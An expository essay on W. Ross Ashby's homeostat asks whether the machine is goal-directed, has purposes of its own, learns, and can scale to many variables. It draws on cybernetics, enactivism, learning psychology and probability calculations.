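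The formal version is stricter. Kenton and colleagues require that a policy respond to a change in the objective, and that this response disappear when the system's actions can no longer affect anything. Otherwise, the policy might be changing for some reason other than its consequences. Suppose Ashby clamps magnet 2 at 50 degrees, so that no uniselector setting can move it. The uniselector steps endlessly if the relay's limit is 45 degrees, but stops if he raises the limit to 60. The uniselector's setting still depends on the objective even though it cannot affect the outcome, so the homeostat fails this part of the test.

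That failure may be due more to the test than to the homeostat. A rat will also keep trying for a while to open a cage that it cannot open. The theorem that their method finds the right agents assumes that an agent always makes the best choice and never changes its policy without a reason. The homeostat breaks the second assumption whenever it exchanges one good setting for another, as it did over the two reversals of the one-unit run. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the formal verdict on the homeostat, and the informal verdict is safer to rely on.

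| Definition | Pendulum | Thermostat | Homeostat | Kitten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues: active and corrected by negative feedback | no | yes | yes at rest, doubtful while searching | yes |
| Taylor: a desire and a belief | no | no | no | probably |
| Ashby: returns to a resting state | yes | yes | yes | yes, once it has learned |
| Sommerhoff and Nagel: independent parts compensate | no | yes | yes, after a search | yes |
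| Dennett: a goal helps prediction | no | slightly | for the outcome, not the route | yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts if its actions have different effects | no | no | yes informally, no formally | yes |

### Stricter definitions, and how much the observer decides

Some later definitions require more. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts from the criterion of Kenton and colleagues but requires three abilities: generating actions, modelling their outcomes and adapting. The homeostat has the first and third in a simple form but lacks the second, since it cannot predict what a setting will do. *A Matter of Time* (2026) cites the 1943 paper and accepts that a system can compensate for disturbances and return to a viable state, but counts this as agency only if the system also adjusts itself to what has not happened yet. The homeostat does not, because it responds only once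 a magnet is out of bounds. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes thermostats from agency because they compare the temperature with a set point but do not appraise whether a change is significant. The homeostat's relay does ignore small deflections and react to large ones, but a fixed threshold barely counts as an appraisal.

A more radical criticism is that no such verdict describes the system alone. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that every system with an output can look goal-directed. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C. Dennett's test rules out such cases only after someone has decided what counts as a useful explanation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the 2024 measure and concludes that goal-directedness can only indicate how well a formal model fits a system. The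 number of possible models can be enormous. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a proposed definition that requires searching all possible utility functions, rules that assign a value to each outcome.

Kenton and colleagues concede that whether their method labels something a decision or an objective depends on which variables the modeller includes. This can affect whether the homeostat counts as an agent. It does over minutes, when its uniselectors can move, but not over one second, when they cannot.

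However, the observer has less freedom than it seems. Once two people have agreed on the variables and the length of the test, they can reverse a connection and see whether the magnets come back. The broken thermostat fits its supposed goal only because nobody has interfered with it. If someone rewires its output so that the same signal sets the room to 10°C, it will keep sending that signal. If a similar change carried one of the homeostat's magnets past its limit, the homeostat would start to search, and any observer could watch the uniselectors move.

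## Does the machine have a purpose of its own?

People who agree that the homeostat behaved as if it were trying to keep its magnets near the centre can still disagree about whose aim this was. It may have been the machine's or Ashby's, or only an observer's convenient way of describing what happened. Philosophers call a purpose intrinsic if it belongs to the thing itself and extrinsic if it comes from someone else. A guide dog's behaviour can serve both kinds of purpose at once. The dog crosses the road because its owner wants to reach the other side, but it also has purposes of its own, such as getting its dinner.

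There is a strong case that the homeostat's purpose was Ashby's, because he chose the 45-degree limit. If he had chosen 30 degrees, the machine would have been no better or worse off. An observer who wanted to see the uniselectors move could have counted a runaway as a success. The kitten is different, because a burn is bad for it whatever an observer wants.

### Jonas's argument from need

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas tried to say where this difference comes from. His essay "A Critique of Cybernetics" appeared in 1953, a year after Ashby's book. It was aimed at the 1943 definition of purpose by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, but it applies equally well to the homeostat. The argument has five steps:

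1. A homing torpedo has something like senses and something like muscles, and feedback connects them.
2. The torpedo carries out the purpose of the people who fired it. Serving a purpose is different from having one.
3. Better senses and motors would not change this, because an animal needs something more to connect perception with movement. It sees its prey and gives chase because it is hungry.
4. Hunger comes from metabolism. An organism continually replaces its own material, and must find more in order to go on existing. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off.
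5. The organism can therefore lose its existence by failing to act, so the outcome matters to it. Nothing is at stake for the machine, and so it has no purpose of its own.

The second step proves little by itself, since the guide dog serves a purpose and also has purposes of its own. The argument depends mostly on the last two steps, and both have problems.

The contrast in the fourth step is too sharp. Tardigrades, microscopic animals that live in moss and water, can dry out until their metabolism is undetectable and revive years later. Clinics keep human embryos frozen. Living things can apparently be at rest and still exist. Jonas could reasonably answer that these are pauses in a life that depends on metabolism before and after. But then surviving a period of inactivity does not show that a thing has nothing at stake.

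The trouble with the fifth step is that a candle flame also constantly replaces its material and ceases to exist when it stops doing so, yet hardly anyone thinks that going out matters to the flame. One thing the flame lacks is a way of changing its own arrangement when something goes wrong. The homeostat has this, but it doesn't sustain itself as the flame does. An obvious next move is to require that a system both sustain itself and regulate itself in this way.

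### Limits that follow from self-production

Enactivists do require both. They hold that an organism brings about its mind through its activity in its surroundings, and many of them start from autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. The standard example is a living cell, whose chemical reactions build a membrane that holds together the molecules the reactions need. Maturana and Varela at first called living systems purposeless. Varela later changed his mind, drawing on Jonas and on Immanuel Kant's idea that the parts of an organism exist by means of one another and for one another's sake.

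Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production was not enough to give a system a purpose of its own. A cell either keeps producing itself or it doesn't, so self-production alone cannot explain why one condition is better than another for a cell that is still alive. Di Paolo added a second requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system near the limits of what it can survive distinguishes changes that move it towards those limits from changes that move it away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second.

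The homeostat does not make this distinction, because its relay responds only to the size of the magnet's angle $x$. Whether the magnet is moving outward depends on something else, the sign of

$$x\,\frac{dx}{dt},$$

which is positive when the deflection is growing. If one magnet is at 50 degrees and swinging out while another is at 50 degrees and already coming back, both relays are closed, and either uniselector may move. The second magnet may lose a setting that was about to succeed.

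Ashby could have corrected this by adding a part that sensed the magnet's direction and held the uniselector still while the magnet was returning. The improved machine would at least have distinguished good tendencies from bad ones. But one extra sensor probably wouldn't have given it a purpose of its own if it had none before. In Di Paolo's account, the more important condition is that the limits are those within which the system can keep producing itself.

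Tom Froese and John Stewart applied this criticism directly to Ashby in "Life after Ashby" (2010). Ashby imposed the homeostat's limits from outside, and crossing them did not destroy it. An organism's limits follow from the way it produces itself. This self-production is precarious, meaning that it would stop if the organism's activity stopped. For example, a severe fever damages proteins and membranes that the body needs to make more proteins and membranes, so it does harm even though no one chose the limit.

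Froese and Stewart also traced autopoiesis back to Ashby, and Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, dispute that history. They point out that when Maturana mentioned ultrastability in an early work, he was discussing the nervous system, not the whole organism. But they further sharpen the contrast between the homeostat and a living thing. Ashby's theory describes fixed components that pass through changing states, whereas theories of self-production describe components that themselves come and go. Bich and Arnellos take from the embryologist Paul Weiss a distinction between operation and maintenance. Every activity in a cell helps both to operate and to maintain the others. The homeostat's units acted on one another constantly, but none of them could repair another, so somebody had to replace any valve that burned out.

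### What Ashby's defenders can reply

Natural selection sets an organism's limits before it is born, which weakens the objection that Ashby imposed the machine's limits from outside. A kitten doesn't choose the temperature at which its skin begins to hurt. It inherits a threshold that helped its ancestors survive, and to that extent the threshold is set for it, as Ashby set the limits for the relay.

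Enactivists can answer that purpose depends on why crossing the limit does harm now, whoever or whatever set it. They could accept that a living cell assembled by a chemist from separate molecules had purposes of its own, even though someone had designed it. This position is consistent, but it gives up the part of the complaint about where the limits came from. The remaining complaint is that the homeostat does not produce itself and that failure does it no harm.

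A threshold is distinct from the harm it guards against. The girl who leaned against the hot stove was burned even though she felt no pain to warn her. The homeostat is the opposite case, because its relay acts as a warning when no harm is coming.

Some philosophers think purposes come from selection. On Ruth Millikan's theory, roughly, a heart has the purpose of pumping blood because pumping blood led earlier hearts to be reproduced. A uniselector setting partly fits this account, because the search kept it for steadying the magnets. But Millikan's theory would normally also require successful settings to be copied, and the machine never copied them. The machine did find its own means of steadying the magnets, since Ashby did not choose the setting and may not even have known what it was. The end was still Ashby's, because he chose the test that the setting had to pass.

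A simpler defence is that Ashby was explaining how a system finds a stable field and made no claim about whether stability is good for that system. The limits in his definition of adaptive behaviour come from physiology. Jonas's argument therefore does not count against the theory of ultrastability. But without a claim about value, the theory cannot be used to show that the homeostat had anything to gain from settling.

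*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (Šekrst, 2026) defends Ashby more boldly. In 2006 the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, following Jonas, criticised early cybernetics for reducing purpose to outward behaviour and lacking any "intrinsic teleology", a purpose that comes from within. Šekrst replies that Ashby's essential variables already supply it, because they belong to the system itself, which reorganises itself when one of them passes a threshold. On this account, the system regulates itself by its own norms and does not just react to an external goal.

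This reply conflates two meanings of "internal". The relay was inside the homeostat's case and set off a reorganisation there, but that did not make 45 degrees a good limit for the machine. Šekrst defines a norm functionally, as a limit on viability that triggers reorganisation when the system violates it, and leaves open where norms come from. The homeostat's limit did trigger reorganisation, but it was not a limit on viability, because the machine was just as viable beyond it. Šekrst also writes that self-production generates the limits an organism has to respect. The argument may well succeed for a fungus, because a fungus that runs out of nutrients stops making itself, but Ashby's definition of ultrastability does not include that fact about fungi.

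The enactivists' own position has also been criticised. *Living systems* compares their account with the original theory of autopoiesis, which starts from the same interaction between organism and environment but draws different conclusions. It argues that the dynamics of this interaction do not justify the enactivists' talk of purposes. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) objects that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a reaction's product speeds up the reaction, also meet the definition of self-production. The candle flame raised the same difficulty. Adaptivity excludes the flame by adding regulation, but Ashby had shown that regulation can work blindly. Enactivists still have to explain why self-production and regulation should have a purpose together when neither has one separately.

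### The charge of passivity

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who worked in Bristol, had a different complaint about the homeostat. Walter built small wheeled robots, and Bactra Review's *Vehicles* notes that he gave them the mock-Latin name *Machina* and featured them in *The Living Brain* (1953). He called Ashby's machine *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine. He likened it to a cat or dog by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

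Ashby partly answered this when he remarked that constancy in some variables may need vigorous activity in others. The steady push that left one unit's magnet 10 degrees off centre illustrates this. If the self-feedback were ten times as strong, the magnet would rest only 1 degree off, but the unit's current would still have to supply a force equal to the whole push. If the push slowly changed, the current would have to change by the same amount at either feedback strength. A magnet that hardly moves may therefore depend on a current that keeps changing, and an observer who watches only the magnet will underestimate how active the machine is.

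This addresses only part of the complaint, because all that activity is a response to the push. Without a push, the magnet returns to the centre and the current stops, whereas a cat eventually gets up even if nobody disturbs it.

Ashby's theory can also account for an animal that becomes active without being disturbed, because its essential variables drift on their own. Suppose an animal has a full reserve of 12 units of food, uses one unit an hour and starts to look for more when two are left. It will become active after ten hours, however quiet its surroundings. The homeostat stayed still because its magnets did not drift once they had settled, but the principle of ultrastability allows for such drift.

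Walter's robots were livelier than the homeostat. Their motors kept them roaming, and as a battery ran down, a robot's response to bright light changed so that it could enter a lighted hutch and recharge. Roaming is poor evidence of purpose, since a clockwork toy also roams. The recharging is more interesting because it connected the robot's behaviour with what it needed to keep moving.

The argument over passivity returned in 2013 in the journal *Constructivist Foundations*. In *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013), Stefano Franchi interpreted the homeostat as a thought experiment about whether life is fundamentally heteronomous, meaning governed from outside. Several commentators replied:

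- *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive* accepts this interpretation of Ashby but rejects the theory of life, because living beings actively pursue goals.
- *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013) rejects the interpretation. It distinguishes the constancy of what an organism regulates from the activity of the organism, and a purposeless mechanism from the purposeful organism that the mechanism belongs to.
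- *Interpreting Ashby* traces Franchi's view to the second edition of *Design for a Brain*, and finds that the first edition allows the opposite one.

An organism can have a purpose that the mechanisms inside it lack. A single neuron in a kitten has no purpose concerning the fire, but that does not mean the kitten has none. Similarly, the blind stepping of the uniselectors does not prove that the whole homeostat lacked a purpose. Whether it had one still depends on whether it had needs and produced itself.

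### A homeostat that could destroy itself

A modified homeostat would help to show which of these considerations matters more. Suppose a second relay permanently cuts off the power after four settings in a row have failed. If half of all settings are good and the trials are independent, the chance that a search ends this way is $(1/2)^4=1/16$. The chance of surviving $m$ reversals is

$$\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^m ,$$

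which drops below one half at the eleventh. In Ashby's one-unit run, where the fourth setting after the second reversal was the first to work, the machine would only just have survived.

This change ought to satisfy anyone who objected only that failure had no consequences, but it would not satisfy Jonas. After the power was cut, every magnet, valve and switch would still be there, and an electrician could bypass the relay and restart the same machine. The machine needs power to run but not to exist. This answer is less decisive than it sounds, because tardigrades are organisms and they too can start again after being dried.

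A better enactivist answer is that the second relay is as arbitrary as the first. Ashby could instead have wired it to cut off the power once all four magnets had settled. The machine would have searched in exactly the same way, but success would have shut it down. Only the designer's wiring connects success with survival. The second relay also wouldn't persuade someone who judges purpose by behaviour, because until the machine stopped, it would behave just as it would without the relay.

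A second modification makes the connection less arbitrary. Suppose that wide swings of the magnets splash water out of the troughs. The homeostat cannot work without this water, so a long runaway would destroy its ability to recover. The shape of the troughs would determine the angle at which the damage began, so nobody would have to choose that limit. Suppose also that the water slowly evaporates, and that a pump can replace it only while the magnets are steady. By staying within its limits, the machine would then maintain the water it needs to stay within them.

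Enactivists should find this case harder to dismiss, because it has a small part of the circular dependence they see in a cell. They can still object that the magnets, valves and pump come from a workshop, and that the machine would have to make those too. But organisms do not make everything they need either. Humans cannot make vitamin C, and a hermit crab lives in a shell made by a snail. So enactivists need to say how much a system must make for itself, and why making that much gives it a purpose. Someone on Ashby's side could accept every addition to the machine and say that each one only gives it another variable to regulate. Both sides would predict the same behaviour from the machine with the pump, so watching it run would not settle which was right.

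## Does the homeostat learn?

The homeostat could learn even if it had no purpose of its own, since an improvement in its behaviour might benefit only its owner. To test how far it could learn, Ashby trained it as people train animals.

### Ashby as trainer

Ashby connected three units and wanted the magnet of unit 2 to move up whenever he pushed the magnet of unit 1 down. If it moved down as well, he forced the magnet of unit 3 past its limit.

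In the first two of Ashby's five recorded tests, magnet 2 moved down, so he forced magnet 3 over and the uniselectors changed the settings. In the third, magnet 2 moved up, as required, and Ashby left magnet 3 alone. Magnet 2 moved up again in the fourth and fifth tests.

Ashby defined punishment as stimulation strong enough to make step-functions change. He found reward harder to define. Experimenters had deprived dogs of water and then let them drink through a gullet that opened to the outside, so the water never reached the stomach. The dogs stopped after drinking roughly the amount they lacked, although they were still short of water. Ashby concluded that reward works through special mechanisms that nobody yet understood. He set these aside and assumed that training by reward is not essentially different from training by punishment, because a reward usually supplies something whose absence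 would act as a punishment.

A trainer first decides on the rules and then takes part in the experiment by obeying them. An obedient assistant or an automatic device could fill the second role. Ashby's example was a pike in an aquarium, separated from some minnows by a sheet of glass. The pike hit the glass whenever it dashed at the minnows, and this "trained" it in a way that required no knowledge of pikes.

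Once the rules are fixed, the trainer is one more link in the feedback loop. If the current setting gives the wrong response, a push on unit 1 moves magnet 2 the wrong way, which makes the trainer force magnet 3 past its limit. In Ashby's terms such a path is unstable, so punishing a response means that any setting that produces it makes the combined system of trainer and machine unstable. The machine then finds a stable field in the usual way. The trainer also has to stop punishing when the right response comes, because no setting could last if he forced magnet 3 over after every test.

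This analysis implies that the machine can lose a trained response after the trainer leaves, a consequence Ashby did not discuss. When the trainer is absent, a setting that gives the wrong response may also be stable. The machine then keeps the trained response only because nothing makes it search again. If some other disturbance starts a search, that search is not biased towards the trained response. If half of all settings produce that response, the machine has an even chance of losing it.

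### Why Pavlov's experiments are different

The British psychologist G. C. Grindley trained guinea-pigs to turn their heads when a buzzer sounded. They got a carrot for turning right and nothing for turning left. Pavlov's experiments also had a signal, a response and then food, but the experimenter decided on every stimulus before the session began. Psychologists call Pavlov's procedure conditioning and Grindley's instrumental learning. Ashby argued that the two experiments really do differ in structure, because only Grindley's contains feedback.

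He supported this with an experiment in which Elmer Culler and colleagues switched from one procedure to the other. They paired a tone with a shock to a dog's leg. After a few sessions, the tone alone made the dog struggle and pull back its leg. They then gave the shock after the tone only if the dog had not raised its foot. The dog quickly came to bend its leg neatly instead of struggling.

Ultrastability fits the second stage of Culler's experiment well, since raising the foot prevented the shock and so let that behaviour last. But it does not explain the first stage. There the shocks came whatever the dog did, so they would have changed the step-functions under every field if they were strong enough, and under none if they were too weak. An ultrastable dog would have either kept changing its behaviour at random or kept its old behaviour. Culler's dog instead came to respond to the tone.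 Ashby had proposed a separate mechanism for this kind of learning in his 1950 paper "A New Mechanism Which Shows Simple Conditioning".

### What Ashby claimed and what he conceded

Asaro describes Ashby's theory as a way to explain both learning and biological adaptation by a single type of physical mechanism. Ashby was more cautious in 1952, when he said he did not intend to propose a theory of learning or memory, because such a theory would have to fit all the facts about them and his subject was adaptation.

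Ashby started from the idea that learning is a change in behaviour caused by past experience. He pointed out that a motor-car after an accident also fits this description, so most psychologists add that the later behaviour must be better adapted. The homeostat met both conditions when it restored stability in the ring of three units, and it responded in the new way to later pushes. He called this "rudimentary" learning and memory.

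Two chapters later, Ashby described how the homeostat differs from an animal. One difference is that the homeostat either fails completely or succeeds completely, whereas a child's education improves year by year. In one run, three trials failed and the fourth succeeded.

The other, more damaging difference is that the homeostat loses its old adaptation when it acquires a new one. If it adapts to environment A and then to environment B, it has to discard the settings that suited A to find ones that suit B. When it returns to A, it has to adapt again, and does so no faster than the first time. Ashby remarked that a child who learns two times three does not thereby forget two times two.

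Suppose one setting in ten suits A, one in ten suits B, and the two are independent. Once B has forced the homeostat to search, its new setting has a one-in-ten chance of also suiting A, the same as if it had never been exposed to A. Since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments of 1885, psychologists have measured memory by how much less time people need to relearn something than they needed to learn it. By this measure, the homeostat's average saving is zero.

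Later learning can damage earlier learning, an effect psychologists call retroactive inhibition. In *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1956) looked for the conditions under which this would not happen, and concluded that a system must use separate parts to learn different things.

### One setting for two environments

The homeostat can keep an adaptation to A while dealing with B if a single setting happens to suit both. Ashby demonstrated this by using a switch to reverse one connection from time to time, so that the machine faced two alternating environments. The first reversal made the uniselector move to its next position, which happened to give stability in both environments, so further reversals caused no more changes. When Ashby pushed a magnet, it returned by a slightly different path depending on which way he had set the switch, so one uniselector setting was producing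 two different stable fields.

Any setting that suited only one environment would have been lost at the next reversal. The two-variable equations used earlier show what kind of setting survives. Let both self-feedbacks be −0.5, let Ashby's switch make $a_{12}$ either 0.8 or −0.8, and let the uniselector choose $a_{21}$. The trace is always −1, so stability depends only on the determinant:

$$D=0.25-a_{12}a_{21}>0 .$$

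| Uniselector's value of $a_{21}$ | $D$ when $a_{12}=0.8$ | $D$ when $a_{12}=-0.8$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.81 | −0.31 | lost at the next reversal |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.41 | kept |

Both determinants are positive only if $a_{21}$ lies between about −0.31 and 0.31. In this example, the search therefore selects a connection so weak that the direction of Ashby's switch hardly matters. If $a_{21}$ is equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1, about 66 per cent of settings are stable with the switch in a given position, but only 31 per cent with it in either position.

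When the homeostat had to adapt to two environments, it had to find one arrangement that suited both. It did not store an adaptation to each and switch between them. Ashby compared this with a cat that has to catch both mice, which tend to run into corners, and birds, which tend to fly upwards. His other example, a snake, is a better comparison because its way of moving works in both undergrowth and water, so it does not need to remember one method while it uses another. Ashby recognised that finding a single arrangement becomes hopelessly slow when there are many environments.

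### The argument at the Macy conference

Several people at the 1952 Macy conference questioned whether the homeostat learned at all. Malapi-Nelson quotes much of the exchange from the published transcript of Ashby's talk, *Homeostasis*.

Julian Bigelow asked how the random discovery of an equilibrium was comparable to learning. Ashby replied, "I don't think it matters. Your opinion is as good as mine." Bigelow said that an animal in a maze does something people call learning, and he granted that the homeostat finds a solution, but he asked why this had to mean that it had learned anything. Ashby answered that, apart from what people know by introspection, the word "learning" is based on observing just this sort of thing.

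The zoologist J. Z. Young objected that the homeostat did not show a change of state. He saw the essence of learning as a system having different properties after going through a procedure. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. Bigelow agreed that it does, and Ashby said, "Well, the homeostat behaves differently."

That is a good answer to Young, because the uniselectors really had moved and the machine did respond differently to a push. It doesn't answer Bigelow, because even if every animal that learns behaves differently afterwards, so does an injured one. Ashby deals with this point better in his book, where he uses the example of a motor-car after an accident to show that a change of behaviour is not enough to count as learning.

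Bigelow then offered his own counterexample. If someone keeps banging a box that has a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom, the ball will eventually fall out. He said this would be learning in Ashby's sense. Walter Pitts, who had helped to found the mathematical study of nerve networks, replied only that the homeostat was "a bit better than that".

Pitts was right, though the quoted part of the transcript doesn't include his reasons. Once the ball has fallen out, nothing more happens to it, and moving the hole would make no difference. A settled homeostat still corrects pushes, and it starts searching again if someone reverses a connection. But it finds a new setting by a method not much more sophisticated than banging the box.

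Bigelow's doubt about whether finding a solution counts as learning is harder to dismiss. Someone who gropes along a wall in the dark may find the light switch without learning where it is. The usual test of learning is whether they find it faster the next time. The homeostat passes this test if nothing has changed in between, since a second push needs no new search. But it passes only because its settings are still where the first search left them. If it has to adapt to something else in the meantime, those settings change, and it has to search again when the first problem returns.

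The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued that the homeostat learned in the same sense as a mechanical mouse built by the mathematician Claude Shannon, which Bigelow agreed was a learning device. The mouse explored a maze by trial and error while relays recorded the direction in which it last left each square, so on a second run it could go straight to the goal. McCulloch's reason was that the mouse learned how to run one maze. The comparison is fair on the question of lost adaptations, since running a second maze would overwrite the mouse's record of the first. But the mouse had a more useful kind of memory, because it stored a direction for each square separately, so a change in one part of the maze did not have to destroy what it had recorded about the rest.

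The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked whether ecological systems learn in approximately the same way as the homeostat, and Hutchinson, the ecologist who had doubted the comparison with ants, said that they definitely do. Ashby would probably have been comfortable with this much broader sense of "learning", since by 1945 he already saw a species' adaptation to its environment as a return to equilibrium (British Library, 2016).

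Malapi-Nelson thinks Ashby's reply to Young won over the audience almost immediately, because cyberneticists were committed to judging a system by its behaviour. The transcript suggests that the audience was less fully persuaded. Bigelow described his box after that reply, and in the passages Malapi-Nelson quotes, Bigelow never says that the homeostat learns. Ashby wrote in his diary that the presentation was highly successful, but also that Bigelow had insisted random searching had no advantage over systematic searching.

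Bigelow's last point was reasonable, but it has little bearing on learning. A person with a bunch of unfamiliar keys may try them in order or at random. Either way, they have learned which key opens the door if they can pick it out again tomorrow. The better reason to doubt that the homeostat learns is that it retains so little, and a systematic search would have the same defect if it kept no record of what it found.

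### Sudden success and gradual strengthening

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike made "trial and error" a standard term in the study of learning, but he meant something different from what the homeostat does. In experiments he published in 1898, he shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open, such as by pulling a loop. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it happened to pull the loop. When Thorndike put it back, it usually struggled in much the same way again. Over many trials, its escape times fell unevenly until it pulled the loop almost at once. According to his law of effect, a response followed by satisfaction becomes more strongly connected to the situation, and a response followed by discomfort becomes less strongly connected to it.

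When the homeostat succeeds, its settings stay as they are and are not strengthened. Ashby likewise defines trial and error as ending at the first success. A cat that worked this way would escape quickly on its second trial and every later one, as long as nothing started a new search.

Principia Cybernetica Web describes learning much as Thorndike did, as a process in which different rules compete within an organism and those that receive the most reinforcement come to dominate. The site lists the homeostat as the first formal model of this process. But the homeostat uses only one setting at a time and keeps no record of how well the others worked, so it has no competing rules to reinforce.

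The difference can be hard to see in data. Suppose that half of a homeostat's settings give the right response, and that each failure leads to a new setting chosen independently. The chance that it responds correctly on trial $n$ is

$$P_n=1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^n,$$

or 50 per cent, then 75, then 87.5. Now suppose that an animal begins with a 50 per cent chance of responding correctly, and that every trial moves this chance halfway towards certainty, because success strengthens the right response and failure weakens the wrong one. Its chances are also 50, 75 and 87.5 per cent. Averaged over a large group, a hundred sudden learners would produce the same smooth curve as a hundred gradual ones.

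Individual records can distinguish a homeostat from a gradual learner. After a correct response on the first trial, a homeostat never makes a mistake, whereas a gradual learner has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong on the second trial and about a 42 per cent chance of making at least one later mistake. Ashby's five tests were too few to reveal this difference, because after two wrong responses a gradual learner would give three right ones in a row about 79 per cent of the time.

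Ashby may therefore have conceded slightly too much when he wrote that living things almost universally improve by degrees. In the early 1960s, the psychologists William Estes and Gordon Bower used comparisons of this kind to argue that people learn some simple associations in a single step. But a puppy getting steadier on its legs is a single animal, so averaging over a group cannot explain its gradual progress.

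The homeostat also works differently from learning as Thorndike later described it. By 1932, he had largely given up the idea that discomfort weakens a response, because punishment had little direct effect in his experiments. The homeostat, however, changes its settings only when something goes wrong. Ashby's account therefore depends on his assumption that reward is essentially like punishment, which he needed to cover Grindley's experiment with a carrot as well as Culler's with a shock.

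### What carries over to new cases

Animals also apply what they have learned to new cases, and the homeostat does this to a limited extent. Its currents are roughly proportional to the magnets' deflections, so a setting that brings a magnet back from 10 degrees to the left will normally bring it back from 20 degrees to the right. In the trainer run, a setting that moved magnet 2 up when Ashby pushed magnet 1 down should also have moved magnet 2 down when he pushed magnet 1 up, without separate training. But in the glass-fibre run, the machine's settings failed once the fibre was gone.

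The homeostat carries nothing over from one problem to the next. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that had to find which of two objects hid some food, with a new pair of objects for each problem. The first problems took them many trials. After several hundred problems, they usually chose correctly from the second trial onwards, because they could tell from their first choice which object to pick. They had learned how to solve problems of that type. If its problems were equally hard and unrelated, the homeostat would need as many trials on average for its hundredth as for its first, because it cannot change how it searches.

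## Can the method work in a system with many variables?

Ashby thought the most serious difficulty with the theory was that a system much larger than the homeostat might take too long to find a stable field. For an animal, "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure".

His first calculation concerned the number of environments an animal has to cope with. Suppose that one field in ten suits any given environment, that the chances are independent, and that finding a field for one environment takes a second on average. A field that suits $N$ environments then turns up once in $10^N$ trials, and the average search takes

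$$t=\frac{10^N}{10}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Three environments take 100 seconds, but twenty take about 3 billion centuries, more than twenty times the age of the universe. A faster machine would not help much. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 300 years for twenty environments, and with nine more it would again need about 3 billion centuries.

Ashby's formula assumes independence, so it overstates the difficulty of adapting to similar environments and understates the difficulty of adapting to conflicting ones. When environments are similar, a field that suits one will often suit the next. In the earlier example with a reversing switch, where the environments conflict, 43 per cent of settings would have suited both positions if suiting one were independent of suiting the other, but only 31 per cent did.

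Ashby's second calculation concerned the number of variables. He asked whether a homeostat with a hundred units could adapt, and then considered the human brain. If people had to wait for one field to give them all their adult abilities at once, he wrote, they would wait for ever. Yet nearly every infant becomes a competent adult within twenty years. Ashby attributed this discrepancy to an assumption he had made for convenience, that every main variable constantly affects every other, rather than to a fault in ultrastability itself.

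### Three ways for a thousand variables to settle

To show how much this assumption matters, Ashby imagined $N$ variables, each with a chance $p$ of becoming stable in any one second. He compared three arrangements. The variables may all have to succeed in the same second, or they may succeed one after another, or each may search on its own while the others do the same. With a thousand variables and $p=1/2$, the average times are very different:

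| Arrangement | Average time | With $N=1000$, $p=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | $1/p^N$ | $2^{1000}$ seconds, or about $3\times10^{291}$ centuries |
| One after another | $N/p$ | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Each on its own | the longest of $N$ separate waits | about 11 seconds |

The last figure comes from the chance that all thousand have finished after $t$ seconds, which is

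$$\left(1-2^{-t}\right)^{1000}.$$

The probability that all thousand variables have succeeded is 38 per cent after ten seconds and 61 per cent after eleven. Ashby estimated the wait as roughly $1/p$, but that is the average for a single variable, not for the slowest of a thousand.

The 1952 edition gives about 8 minutes for the second arrangement and half a second for the third, but neither figure follows from its formulas. Ashby apparently multiplied by $p$ where he should have divided, since a thousand times one half is 500 seconds, or about 8 minutes. The error doesn't affect his argument, because both the printed and the corrected times are negligible beside $10^{291}$ centuries.

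He illustrated the same point with passing cars. Suppose someone wants to see number-plates ending in each digit from 0 to 9, in order. If ten consecutive cars must show the digits, the wait is about 10,000,000,000 cars. If the observer can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, ignoring the cars in between, the wait is 100 cars. (Ashby wrote "about fifty", another slip.) Crystals grow in the second way. A visible crystal contains billions of molecules, which would never all fall into place at the same instant, but each one can join whenever it happens to arrive in the right position.

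Both examples include a way of keeping partial successes. The observer remembers which digits have gone past, and the crystal retains its molecules. A fully connected ultrastable system has no such mechanism, because a jump in any step-function can upset variables that had already settled. The arithmetic therefore shows that Ashby needed a way to keep partial successes, but it does not provide one.

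### How often a random system is stable

The figure of one half per variable was only an illustration. To get some evidence, Ashby made up matrices of random whole numbers between −9 and +9, using the same book of random numbers as for the homeostat, and tested whether linear systems with those coefficients were stable. One of his three-variable matrices was

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-3&-8\\-5&4&-2\\-4&-4&-9\end{pmatrix}.$$

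Its roots satisfy $\lambda^3+6\lambda^2-86\lambda+133=0$. A stable system must have only positive coefficients in this equation, so the −86 means this one is unstable. The work per matrix grew roughly as the fifth power of the number of variables, which limited his samples to small systems.

To be stable, a system of $n$ variables has to pass $n$ tests of this kind. If each test independently eliminated half the candidates, the chance of stability would be $1/2^n$, which is correct for one variable and two. The chance is higher if every variable has negative self-feedback, so that it would settle if left alone. For two variables it is then 3/4 instead of 1/4, because the system is unstable only when the cross-connections have the same sign and outweigh the self-feedback. Ashby admitted that his results "prove little", but he recommended treating large systems as unstable unless there was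 evidence to the contrary.

Later work supports him on this. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971), in *On the synthesis of general systems*, extended his analysis and found that the probability of stability in linear systems falls exponentially as variables are added. It can fall faster still. In 2006 the physicists David Dean and Satya Majumdar studied symmetric random matrices, in which each variable affects another exactly as strongly as the other affects it. They calculated that the chance of every root being negative falls roughly as

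$$e^{-0.275\,n^2}.$$

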